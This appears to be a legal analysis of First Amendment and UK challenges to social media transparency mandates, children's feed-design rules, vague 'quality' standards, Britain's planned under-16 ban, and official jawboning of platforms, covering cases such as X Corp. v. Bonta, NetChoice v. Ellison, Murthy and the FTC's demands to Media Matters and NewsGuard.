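California's 2022 design code for online services that children are likely to use required companies to report whether their products could expose children to harmful content. To answer, a company must judge which of other people's posts harm children. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that such a report goes well beyond commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found the duty probably unconstitutional. A duty to report how many under-13s' accounts a company had closed would have been much safer, because the company would be reporting a number rather than an opinion about content.

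Courts can strike down a required disclosure that is true if its subject is controversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made some anti-abortion clinics tell patients about the state's free or low-cost abortions. The state did offer them, but the Court said abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts have since disagreed about which controversies count, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let a city require phone shops to warn customers about radiation, because the warning didn't make the shops take sides in a heated political dispute. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists dispute the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough to make a warning controversial, nearly any health warning about social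 media will fail.

Florida's 2021 law shows that a requirement to disclose facts can fail in court because it is too burdensome. The Eleventh Circuit accepted the duties to publish moderation standards and to tell users how many people had viewed their posts. It reasoned that users give up their data in exchange for the service and should know the terms. But it rejected a duty to give users a thorough explanation whenever a platform removed a post. Platforms remove millions of posts a day, and Florida allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim. If a platform removed a million posts a day and got one explanation in 10,000 wrong, it could owe $10 million for each day. A cautious company would leave up posts it had the right to remove.

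The Fifth Circuit upheld a similar duty in Texas, where companies risked injunctions but not damages. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody* for reasons unrelated to disclosure, so the disagreement between the two circuits remains. A short standard explanation with modest penalties would have a much better chance of being upheld than Florida's version.

Some judges would narrow the test further, to laws that correct misleading advertising as Ohio's did. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal considered a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and leaned towards calling them factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied intermediate scrutiny because the case was so different from the advertising dispute in Zauderer. He refused to block the law but warned that the challenger, Elon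 Musk's company xAI, might still win. If other judges follow him, states will have to justify even routine statistical disclosures more carefully.

### One form, two answers

California's AB 587 required social media companies to report twice a year whether and how their terms of service addressed hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category.

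X sued, and the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these category reports were probably unconstitutional. The judges said that a company's existing terms may be commercial speech, but its opinions about those terms are not. They also objected that companies would have to describe their practices in the state's language. For example, a platform might use its own rule against "abuse" to remove a post calling every member of a religion a terrorist. To fill in California's form, it would have to decide whether the post was racism, extremism or harassment, and that choice would express a view because people disagree bitterly about such labels.

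In February 2025 California settled with X, agreeing not to enforce the requirement for category reports and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal costs. Companies must still post their terms of service.

New York's Hateful Conduct Law, which followed a racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022, raised a similar question. It required social media networks to let users report hateful conduct and to publish a policy on how they respond. Eugene Volokh, a law professor and blogger, and the video site Rumble sued. FIRE, the free-speech group that represents them, reports in *Volokh v. James* that in August 2025 the Second Circuit found the law's "most natural" reading unconstitutional. On that reading, each network had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. But two of the three judges thought the law might require only a neutral disclosure, and the panel asked New York's highest court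 which reading was correct.

On 23 June 2026, a divided New York court held that networks need not refer to the state's definition of hateful conduct. Freeman (2026), in *Plaintiff Social Media Platforms Brought Suit in Federal Court*, notes that they need not respond to users' reports either. Lawyers Mann and Polster (2026), in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law*, expect the law to survive when the Second Circuit applies this reading. If it does, that will be because it requires rather little. A network could apparently comply by publishing a page saying that it reads complaints and acts on those about content that breaks its rules.

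X then lost a case in New York much like the one it had won in California. The Stop Hiding Hate Act requires companies to disclose how they moderate the same kinds of content, and MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025) reports that X argued the two states' laws were identical in all material respects. On 26 August 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed the case. According to Stempel (2026) in Reuters, he rejected X's claim that the law made it disclose "highly sensitive and controversial speech". Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) quotes his view that New York was only making companies "speak truthfully about their offerings".

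Cronan's approach fits the Second Circuit's remark that moderation policies may be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". That seems right for a company that reports its own rules under its own headings, but the Ninth Circuit's position is stronger where the state supplies the headings. A state could avoid the argument by asking each platform for its rules and the number of removals under each one. It would then be hard to compare X's "abuse" with TikTok's "hate speech", and comparison is much of what legislators want.

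The table compares the laws by what they made companies say. Most of these rulings are preliminary.

| Law | What the company had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2021 | Its rules and view counts | Probably valid |
| Florida, 2021 | A thorough reason for each removal | Probably invalid |
| California, AB 587 | How its rules treat five state-chosen subjects | Probably invalid |
| New York, Stop Hiding Hate Act | Much the same | Valid, according to a trial judge |
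| New York, Hateful Conduct Law | Its own policy, in its own words | Probably valid |
| California design code | Whether its product could expose children to harmful content | Probably invalid |

### Health warnings, and the other Minnesota lawsuit

NetChoice has two cases called *NetChoice v. Ellison*, both before Judge Nancy Brasel in Minnesota. The 2025 case concerns section 325M.33, the disclosure law, and the 2026 case concerns section 325M.335, which requires health warnings.

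The warning would appear every time a user of any age opened a platform. Users would have to leave or acknowledge "the potential for harm", and could not turn the warning off permanently, according to NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The Minnesota Department of Health writes the text and replaced its February wording in June. MPR News (2026) quoted an early example: "Many images are edited and may affect self-esteem and mood."

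Minnesota's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) opens by comparing the platforms to tobacco companies. The comparison probably helps the state more politically than legally. Doctors agree that cigarettes cause cancer, but researchers still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager, let alone older adults.

Two federal courts have ruled against similar warnings. The Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas law that made pornography sites warn of health effects, citing "dueling experts", and noted that Texas hadn't shown it had tried a public information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that Judge William Martínez blocked a Colorado law that required warnings to minors about the health effects of social media. He thought the state itself could give minors this information.

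New York's more carefully drafted warning says that the Surgeon General "has warned" of harms from excessive use, which is literally true. But *NIFLA* suggests that being true may not be enough to make the warning constitutional.

Minnesota has agreed not to enforce its warning-label requirement while the case is pending, according to ungovr (2026), a site that tracks such laws. The two sides were still arguing in August (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026). A win for NetChoice in the warning-label case wouldn't settle the 2025 case, because section 325M.33 requires companies to disclose information about themselves, not to show users a message from the state.

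### Section 325M.33, item by item

NetChoice sued over section 325M.33 on 30 June 2025, the day before it took effect. It argued that ranking algorithms are editorial decisions, and that Minnesota can't force platforms to disclose them, just as it couldn't force a newspaper to reveal how it chooses stories. NetChoice also argued that the phrase "the quality of content" is too vague and that the algorithms are trade secrets, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, so Judge Brasel is not bound by the reasoning of the Second or Ninth Circuits.

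The activity statistics are the easiest part to defend, because figures such as the number of replies the median account posts are factual and politically uncontroversial. NetChoice's better objection is to the scale of the counting. The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* limit "user" to people located in Minnesota but put no such limit on "account holder", the term in the statistics clause, so a platform must count accounts worldwide. Legislators could fix this by changing a word or two.

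The limits on activity are nearly as safe, but the statute defines an account interaction as something that "could have a negative impact" on someone else, and lists liking a post as an example. A company that reports its limits on "excessive" interactions therefore arguably endorses the idea that likes can hurt people. It could avoid this by publishing the numbers without the word "excessive".

For notifications, a company must use the state's definition of "time sensitive", which covers content that the user has welcomed and that soon loses its value. The Second Circuit was concerned about a similar requirement in *Volokh*, but this definition takes no side on any controversial issue, so it should cause few legal problems.

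The clause requiring platforms to explain how they assess quality is much harder to defend, because *Moody* protects a company's judgments about which posts deserve an audience. Requiring disclosure about predictions of engagement would be safer, at least before a judge who agreed with Davila that those predictions carry no message. NetChoice can also cite a 2019 Fourth Circuit ruling that Maryland couldn't make newspapers publish details of the political adverts on their websites.

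Minnesota has a decent answer. Its law doesn't define quality or list subjects as California's does, and a company that doesn't assess quality can presumably say so. A company that discloses that it gives quality a weight of 0.6 and a reply a weight of 10 is describing its product. The newspaper comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that a public figure suing for libel can question journalists about their editorial decisions. A court would probably uphold this clause if it followed Cronan and block it if it followed the Ninth Circuit.

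The clause's vagueness makes it riskier. Jane Kirtley, a media law professor at the University of Minnesota, says in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* (2025) that challenges to vague speech laws have succeeded before. But only the attorney general can sue under the Minnesota Legislature's *Enforcement Authority* (2024), which limits the danger because companies don't face the user lawsuits possible in Florida.

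The experiments clause is the most likely to fail. Its strengths are that the results are facts and that it sorts them by what users or the platform itself think of the content. But it has no exception for trivial experiments or trade secrets. The definition of "user" narrows the clause a little, since an experiment counts only if it includes 1,000 people in Minnesota. The state has about 1.7% of the US population, so a test on a random sample of Americans would have to include about 59,000 people to count. Large platforms run many tests that size, and a judge applying intermediate scrutiny would ask why Minnesota needs the results of all of them.

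Another difficulty, Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest, is that judges seem warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of ones that explain how it works. An entry saying that a new ranking showed users more posts they thought were bad explains how the product works and also makes it look harmful.

Brasel does not appear to have ruled yet. MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law* gives 23 January 2026 as the date for the last brief. Attorney General Keith Ellison agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until Brasel decides whether to block it. The members include Meta, TikTok, X, YouTube, Snapchat and Reddit, so the agreement covers most of the companies legislators had in mind.

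### What officials might do with the answers

Ellison says that companies have tested addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". Disclosure would let users choose between platforms with some idea of what each one rewards, and let researchers work without a company's permission. With a public record of ranking changes, the emergency changes that distorted the 2020 Facebook trial would probably have come to light much sooner.

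Opponents think officials would use the disclosed information to pressure companies. Paul Taske of NetChoice told The Minnesota Star Tribune that government can't directly change how algorithms distribute posts, and "it can't do it indirectly either".

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that laws requiring platforms to disclose their editorial practices are unconstitutional. His main reason is that an official who wants to check a disclosure has to examine the editorial decisions behind it. If a platform told Minnesota that its ranking gave quality a weight of 0.6, an attorney general who doubted the figure could demand the code, the test results and the emails of the staff who chose it. Knowing this, companies might adjust their rankings to please whoever held the office.

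Some evidence supports this worry. In January 2021, days after Twitter banned Donald Trump, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded its records on content moderation. In its suit against New York, X quoted a letter in which the sponsors of the Stop Hiding Hate Act said that Musk had a "disturbing record" on content moderation. Paxton is a Republican and the sponsors are Democrats, so either party may dislike how officials use disclosure requirements.

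Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, favours transparency laws but shares part of Goldman's concern. In *Platform Transparency and the First Amendment* (2023), she warns that laws like those in Texas and Florida can give state officials influence over what platforms allow. She has also urged supporters of transparency to work out which information justifies the burden of disclosing it before they demand it.

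Keller's position is more workable because Goldman's would rule out nearly every useful disclosure about ranking, including routine ones that no official could exploit. A legislature could answer much of Goldman's objection by having independent auditors check the disclosures and letting the attorney general sue only over false or missing facts. Section 325M.34 includes neither safeguard and lets the attorney general "investigate and bring an action".

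### Why Britain argues about proportionality

British courts also recognise a right not to express an opinion. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a Northern Irish bakery didn't have to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". But a company that reports how many children saw videos of dangerous stunts is not expressing an opinion, so a challenge to an Ofcom notice would depend on whether the demand was proportionate.

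The difference matters most for the risk summaries that the largest services must publish, which resemble those the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring. In Britain, a company would have to argue that its summary cost too much, exposed trade secrets or gave the public too little information to justify the intrusion.

Ofcom can also fix a poorly framed disclosure request more easily than Minnesota can. If Ofcom asked for every experiment and a company showed that only the ranking experiments were useful, it could narrow the request in its final notice, whereas Minnesota's legislators would have to amend the statute.

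## Rules that target design instead of content

In 2026 Minnesota's legislators banned infinite scroll and autoplay on children's accounts, though they never passed a general quality standard for feeds. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts so that the feed never ends, and autoplay starts a video without a click. Other states have targeted notifications and default settings. Design rules appeal to states partly because they apply regardless of what a post says. Officials don't have to judge anyone's speech, and the state can hope that courts will apply intermediate scrutiny instead of strict scrutiny.

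### Testing a rule for neutrality

In a March 2026 ruling on California's design code for children, the Ninth Circuit explained that judges first ask whether a rule affects expression at all and, if it does, then decide whether it is content-based or content-neutral.

A design rule can be content-based even if its wording is neutral. Suppose a state bans autoplay for every video but can defend the ban only by arguing that autoplay spreads political lies. That reason depends on what the videos say, so a court would treat the ban as content-based. The state would have a stronger case if it argued that autoplay keeps children awake.

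### One feature at a time

In *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025), Judge Timothy Brooks of the Western District of Arkansas thought infinite scroll was hardly expressive, because users could reach the same posts by clicking a button to load more. The button would also give them a moment to stop. He took the same view of autoplay. He cited only an article in a business ethics journal as evidence that stopping points help users, but a rule that barely touches speech doesn't need much evidence. Minnesota is in the same federal circuit as Arkansas, so its ban probably has a good chance of being upheld, although one trial judge's view doesn't bind another.

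SB 976, the California law that also restricts personalised feeds, barred platforms from notifying children at night or during school hours without a parent's consent. Judge Davila blocked this part in December 2024. He applied intermediate scrutiny, and the rule failed because it covered social media companies but not other websites, so a sports site could still have notified children at night. California could have covered every site, but then it would have had to justify restricting far more senders. The state did not appeal this part of the ruling.

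SB 976 also required platforms to hide like counts from minors unless a parent chose otherwise. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was content-based because it restricted platforms according to what they said. A platform could show a 15-year-old a post, and presumably tell her that people had reacted to it, but not that 4,000 people had liked it. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

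Another default made minors' accounts private, so only people they had connected with could see or answer their posts. The same judges found this default content-neutral because it applied regardless of what the posts said, and they found that it survived intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that teenagers who can't perform for a worldwide audience will spend less time seeking its approval. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that the ruling cleared the way for the private-mode rule to take effect.

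The private-mode rule restricts much more speech than the like-count rule. In private mode, a teenager who posts a video about her band can't reach strangers, while hiding the like count removes only one number from what her viewers see. The broader restriction survived because it applies equally to all messages. Courts choose the test based on the kind of restriction before they consider its size, so a legislature can sometimes improve a law's chances of being upheld by restricting more speech.

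A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* on the Ninth Circuit's ruling finds a similar problem in how the judges handled challenges to a whole law. They rejected the challenge to the feed rule because NetChoice hadn't shown how it would apply across the internet, but they blocked the like-count rule for every website without such evidence. The comment suggests that California might have saved the like-count rule by writing only "feedback", because the judges could not then have pictured all its uses so easily. It also points out that the voluntary filters the judges preferred differ little from a setting that parents can switch off. Both criticisms seem fair.

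Florida's law covers platforms based on their design features. Children under 14 may not hold accounts on platforms with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, like counts or livestreaming, and those aged 14 and 15 need a parent's consent. A trial judge blocked the law, calling it "an extraordinarily blunt instrument", but a divided Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce it during the appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority found the law content-neutral because it defines platforms by "a form of expression, not a subject matter". The majority also noted that the law does not restrict older teenagers and bars younger children only from creating accounts.

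Florida's list includes like counts, but the law doesn't forbid platforms to show them, which is probably why the Eleventh Circuit's ruling doesn't conflict with the one in California. An account ban is still a heavier burden than any rule about a single feature. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has written that the challengers to a Mississippi law requiring parental consent for minors' accounts are likely to win, so the Supreme Court may be less favorable to such laws than the Eleventh Circuit.

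| Rule | How judges classified it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| No infinite scroll or autoplay | Hardly expressive | Probably valid |
| No night or school notifications from social media | Reviewed under intermediate scrutiny | Probably invalid |
| Like counts hidden by default | Content-based | Probably invalid |
| Private accounts by default | Content-neutral | Probably valid |
| No accounts for young children on platforms with listed features | Content-neutral | Probably valid |

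### When the rule names a harm

Act 901, the Arkansas law at issue in Brooks, barred any "design, algorithm, or feature" that a platform knew, or should have known, would cause a user to buy drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. It did not list specific features. Arkansas argued that the law was neutral because it targeted results and not content.

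Brooks answered with the example of YouTube, which usually recommends more of whatever people have searched for. If someone searches for how to tie a noose, YouTube should probably know that recommending more such videos could lead to a suicide. To avoid liability, it would have to treat that search differently from a search for cat videos, solely because of what the videos are about.

He therefore applied strict scrutiny to the parts on drugs, eating disorders and suicide. They restricted too much, because one susceptible user could make a platform liable for posts that are harmless to most people. They also restricted too little, because Netflix could keep showing a drama that depicts a suicide while YouTube risked liability for clips from it.

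The part on addiction doesn't obviously depend on subject matter, so Brooks assumed it was neutral. It still failed because it covered adults as well as children, and anything that might addict anyone. According to a study that Arkansas gave the court, 5% to 10% of Americans show addicted behaviour. On a platform with a million users in Arkansas, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 people whose addiction some feature might "sustain". Likes and comments are among the features most likely to do this, since they arrive unpredictably and keep people checking, but removing them would restrict everyone else's speech too.

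Brooks said the addiction part would probably be constitutional if Arkansas applied it only to infinite scroll and autoplay. In April 2026 he also blocked Arkansas's Act 900, which would have made platforms regulate minors' access, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026).

Texas was more direct, requiring platforms to filter out posts that promote self-harm, substance abuse or bullying, among other things, before minors could see them. A trial judge called the duty "as content based as it gets". The Fifth Circuit kept it blocked for a different reason, holding that Section 230 overrides it. Texas might overcome a First Amendment objection with better evidence of harm, but that evidence can't resolve the conflict with Section 230. A state in that circuit that copied the filtering in Britain's children's codes would have the same problem.

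### Vague words, and the word "quality"

Courts can also strike down a law for vagueness. Under this doctrine, which comes from the constitutional right to due process, a law is void if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids or is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts require more precision when a law affects speech.

California's design code barred companies from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. It allowed some other uses only if they were in children's "best interests". In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit found these terms too vague.

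California said that "materially detrimental" plainly meant causing meaningful harm, such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser. The judges replied that such cases were easy, but that sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings were hard to judge. If a recommended video keeps a 13-year-old up until midnight, a company can't tell from the code whether that is materially detrimental. The provision also referred to harm to "a child", so a company could violate it by harming one unusually sensitive child, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligence.

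California borrowed "best interests" from family law, where a judge studies one child's circumstances. The judges thought the phrase couldn't work for a company that has to decide in advance for every child who might use its product. The words "reason to know" didn't help, since a company can know all the facts and still not know which count as material harm.

"Addictive" sounds just as vague, but it survived in SB 976 because the statute defines an "addictive feed" by its use of information about the viewer. An engineer can check for that without deciding whether the feed is addictive. The judges added that hard borderline cases don't make a law vague as long as its criteria are clear.

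However, a definition has to cover the term that is unclear. California's design code also restricted "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that undermine users' choices. The code defined "dark patterns", but that restriction failed too because it still depended partly on the unclear idea of material detriment.

A statute that told platforms to favour "quality" would have the same weakness as the design code unless it said how to measure quality. But some definitions that clarify the word would also make the law more plainly content-based.

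| Wording | Vague? | Content-based? |
|---|---|---|
| "Favour high-quality posts" | Probably | Probably |
| "Favour posts from the outlets on this list" | No | Probably, if the state chose them for what they publish |
| "Favour posts that most surveyed users call worth their time" | Mostly not | Disputed |
| "Show at most two posts by one author in every 20" | No | Probably not |

The survey wording looks like the best compromise. A company can count the answers, and the state doesn't decide which subjects or views deserve an audience, though companies would reply that users are rating messages. The limit on authors is the safest option, but it does little for quality beyond making the feed more varied. HF 4400 also relied on users' ratings, but its other terms were too loose.

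Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, points out that the terms that failed in California appear in other states' design codes, so more challenges are likely. Supporters of these laws are not discouraged. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief for one side, stresses in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attacks on both California laws. The record supports her. For instance, the design code's requirement to estimate users' ages is no longer blocked, though the trial judge must reconsider it.

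South Carolina's H. 3431 contains both kinds of rule. It lets users stop a platform from ranking posts with personal data other than their expressed preferences, and makes that the default for known minors. It also requires platforms to take reasonable care in their design to prevent certain harms to minors. NetChoice has sued. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center in Support of Defendant* (2026) defends the data rule with much the same argument EPIC made for SB 976. After the California and Arkansas rulings, the data rule looks more likely to survive in court than the duty to prevent harm.

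### The bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act in 2026. It would require platforms to give minors easy-to-use safeguards and protective default settings, and to give parents their own tools. These parts resemble the private-mode rule that survived in California. The bill would also require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address listed harms, including sexual exploitation, drug use and threats of violence. This requirement is constitutionally riskier, but threats and exploitation are mostly crimes already, so the First Amendment protects much less of that speech than it does posts about dieting.

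The Kids Online Safety Act, a separate Senate bill, would go further by requiring platforms to take reasonable care that their design features don't contribute to foreseeable harms to minors, such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. It resembles Act 901 but is limited to minors. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The current version was still pending when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the field on 24 August 2026.

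Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act in November 2025. It would require large platforms to take reasonable care that their recommender systems don't cause foreseeable injury or death, and would let injured people sue despite Section 230. The bill is not on the Congressional Research Service's August list of platform bills that had passed either chamber.

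Section 230 stopped Texas, but Congress can override it, so it is not an obstacle to these bills. They are still subject to the First Amendment, and any that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Britain's algorithm test

British courts don't sort laws into content-based and content-neutral, so ministers gain less than American lawmakers do by writing rules that avoid content. They have instead used a service's algorithm as a criterion for whether a rule covers it.

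The government limited Category 1 of Ofcom's register to very large services with a recommender system because, on Ofcom's advice, it thought this combination spreads posts quickly and widely. But the regulations' definition of a recommender system covers almost any software that affects how users come across each other's posts.

The Wikimedia Foundation challenged this in 2025 because Wikipedia uses software to help volunteers find new articles that need checking, not to hold readers' attention. It was especially worried about a duty to let adults verify their identity and filter out people who haven't. On a site anyone can edit, a vandal might use such a filter to block the volunteers who correct his edits.

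The High Court dismissed the case because ministers had considered Ofcom's advice and could rationally choose simple criteria. Wikipedia is on Ofcom's watch list, outside Category 1, which only postpones the problem. A test based on whether the software ranks posts to suit each user would have fitted the government's reasoning better.

The planned ban on social media for under-16s raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The government announced it on 15 June 2026, following Australia's example. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, reports that it will cover services that use algorithms and let users interact and post material. The government named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X. Messaging services such as WhatsApp, educational services, online shops and music streaming were expected to be exempt. Ministers planned to make the regulations by the end of 2026 and start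 the ban in spring 2027.

Smith reports that in a debate on 2 November a minister described the last condition as "having an algorithm". Read literally, that excludes almost nothing. Brooks observed in the Arkansas case that even newest-first ordering is an algorithm, so a village forum that lists its latest threads first would meet the condition. The government once estimated that the Online Safety Act covers 25,000 British providers, 80% of which have fewer than ten employees. Smith warns that rules designed for large social media companies will suit most of these providers badly.

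He also notes that the Culture Secretary has suggested the ban might extend to online marketplaces with messaging, which seems to conflict with the exemption expected in June. "Having an algorithm" is too vague a test to meet Article 10's requirement that rules be foreseeable. Ministers could follow California and cover only services that rank posts using information about the viewer. Instagram might then offer under-16s a newest-first version to escape the ban, which would be a good result if ministers object to the algorithm.

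One objection to excluding under-16s from social media is that it is disproportionate. If the recommender system causes the harm, switching it off for them would be less intrusive, and SB 976 takes roughly that approach. A 15-year-old excluded from Instagram loses her friends' posts and her own audience as well as the feed.

Ministers can reasonably reply that an algorithm is both a risk in itself and a sign that a service has other risks. Some of those have little to do with ranking, and the government also plans to block livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s. The algorithm is a fairly good sign, given Ofcom's finding that personalised feeds are the main way children come across harmful content, and the exemption for messaging would let children stay in touch with friends. But this argument supports banning services with several risky features better than it supports banning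 any service with an algorithm.

The ban also depends on age checks at 16, and Ofcom has indicated that there are fewer reliable ways to tell whether someone is under 16 than under 18. Many 16-year-olds have no driving licence or bank card, so a strict check would keep out some people old enough to use the service.

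## Official pressure and the dispute over British rules for American sites

Laws are public, so companies can challenge them in court. Officials can also use informal pressure, often called jawboning, to get through threats or inquiries what they could not lawfully order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) makes the usual distinction that officials may speak, persuade and enforce the law, but may not use threats or regulatory power to make private companies suppress protected speech.

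### Threats, and how hard they are to prove

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's insurance and banking regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their dealings with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she also privately offered to overlook unrelated breaches by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups.

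In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that New York could not coerce insurers into punishing the NRA for its views, because the First Amendment barred the state from doing so itself. The NRA still had to prove the coercion. To tell coercion from persuasion, courts consider the tone of the message, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo, the state official the NRA had sued, immunity because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

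The same line between persuasion and coercion applies to feeds. A governor who says that X's feed is full of rubbish is persuading, but an attorney general who offers to drop an inquiry if X doubles the weight it gives to quality is coercing, even if X's users would prefer the new feed.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows why such cases usually fail. Two states and five social media users sued Biden administration officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In July 2023 a Louisiana judge restricted the officials' contact with platforms. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) criticises that ruling for treating reasonable, non-coercive messages as censorship. The Supreme Court threw out the restrictions 6 to 3 because the challengers lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether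 anyone had been coerced. To have standing, the challengers had to show that a particular platform had restricted their posts because of a particular official, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own rules on COVID-19 and had begun enforcing them before much of the contact took place.

Ranking makes this harder to prove, because an author can see that a post has been removed but not that it has dropped down other people's feeds. Suppose an official pressures X in a letter, and X cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 4. In the ranking example, post A overtakes post B, and post B's author notices only that her post is getting less attention. If X had to publish its weights with the date of each change, she could at least see that the cut came two days after the letter. Disclosure can give speakers the evidence that the challengers in *Murthy* lacked, though Goldman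 is right that it can also give officials something to threaten companies with.

Officials sometimes supply the evidence that they pressured platforms. Techdirt's *Andrew Ferguson stories* reports that Pam Bondi, then attorney general, got Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps she disliked. She boasted about it on Fox News, and in April 2026 a court found a First Amendment violation. Officials who keep quiet about such pressure are much less likely to face a ruling like this.

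### The FTC and the companies that rate news

In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and invited people to report platforms that had banned or demoted them for their views. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspected advertisers of colluding to deprive conservative outlets of revenue. The FTC could not order platforms to carry more conservative posts, because *Moody* bars the government from correcting the mix of views in a feed. But it could demand documents, and in May 2025 it sent demands to three organisations that judge other people's content.

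Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported in 2023 that X was showing big brands' ads next to pro-Nazi posts, and several companies stopped advertising there. The FTC's demand was very broad. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted requests for all the group's communications with anyone about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation, and for the data and code behind its research on social media advertising.

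Media Matters sued, claiming retaliation. To win such a claim, a speaker must show that the First Amendment protected what it did, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness, and that the speech caused the response. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, notes that courts almost never block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it. In October the appeals court voted 2 to 1 to keep her order in place while the FTC appealed. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), the majority observed that the FTC had not said in its demand which law Media Matters might have broken.

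The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, before the appeals court could rule on the injunction itself. In a settlement on 4 May, it confirmed that Media Matters was not a target and promised never to send it a substantially similar demand. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory". The settlement is a good result for Media Matters but a weaker precedent than a final ruling would have been.

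NewsGuard, the news-site rating company discussed earlier, has fared worse. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the company handed over more than 41,000 pages before it sued in February 2026. By then the FTC had also approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that effectively stops Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. In April the FTC reached a settlement with three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, that bars them from steering clients' spending according to views on "the veracity of news reporting" or on journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records as unnecessary.

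Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, though she left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. In October the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about that point, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

The third target was the Global Disinformation Index, a London organisation that sells advertisers a list of sites it considers high-risk. It also sued, and the FTC dropped its demand to the organisation on the same day it dropped the one to NewsGuard.

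The FTC has a respectable argument. Rival companies that agree to boycott someone can break competition law, and a list sold to clients is a commercial product as well as an opinion. The FTC could ban such an agreement if it had evidence of one. But the settlement goes further and bars an agency from applying accuracy or professional standards as criteria on its own initiative.

Many quality laws would use these criteria. Minnesota's bills would have made a form of quality the default for feeds. The FTC has stopped four of the largest advertising groups from making one kind of quality rating the default for advertising. The groups' clients can still ask for ratings, and users can change their feed settings, but few people change a default. Any American law that relied on outside raters would depend on companies that a hostile agency can investigate.

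### What each party fears

Republicans complain about the Biden officials in *Murthy*, and Democrats about the FTC and Brendan Carr's threats to broadcasters. Each side has also needed legal protections that the other won. In 2026 the Supreme Court sided with an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that was fighting a demand for records from New Jersey's Democratic attorney general. Within days Media Matters was citing the ruling in its dispute with the FTC (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

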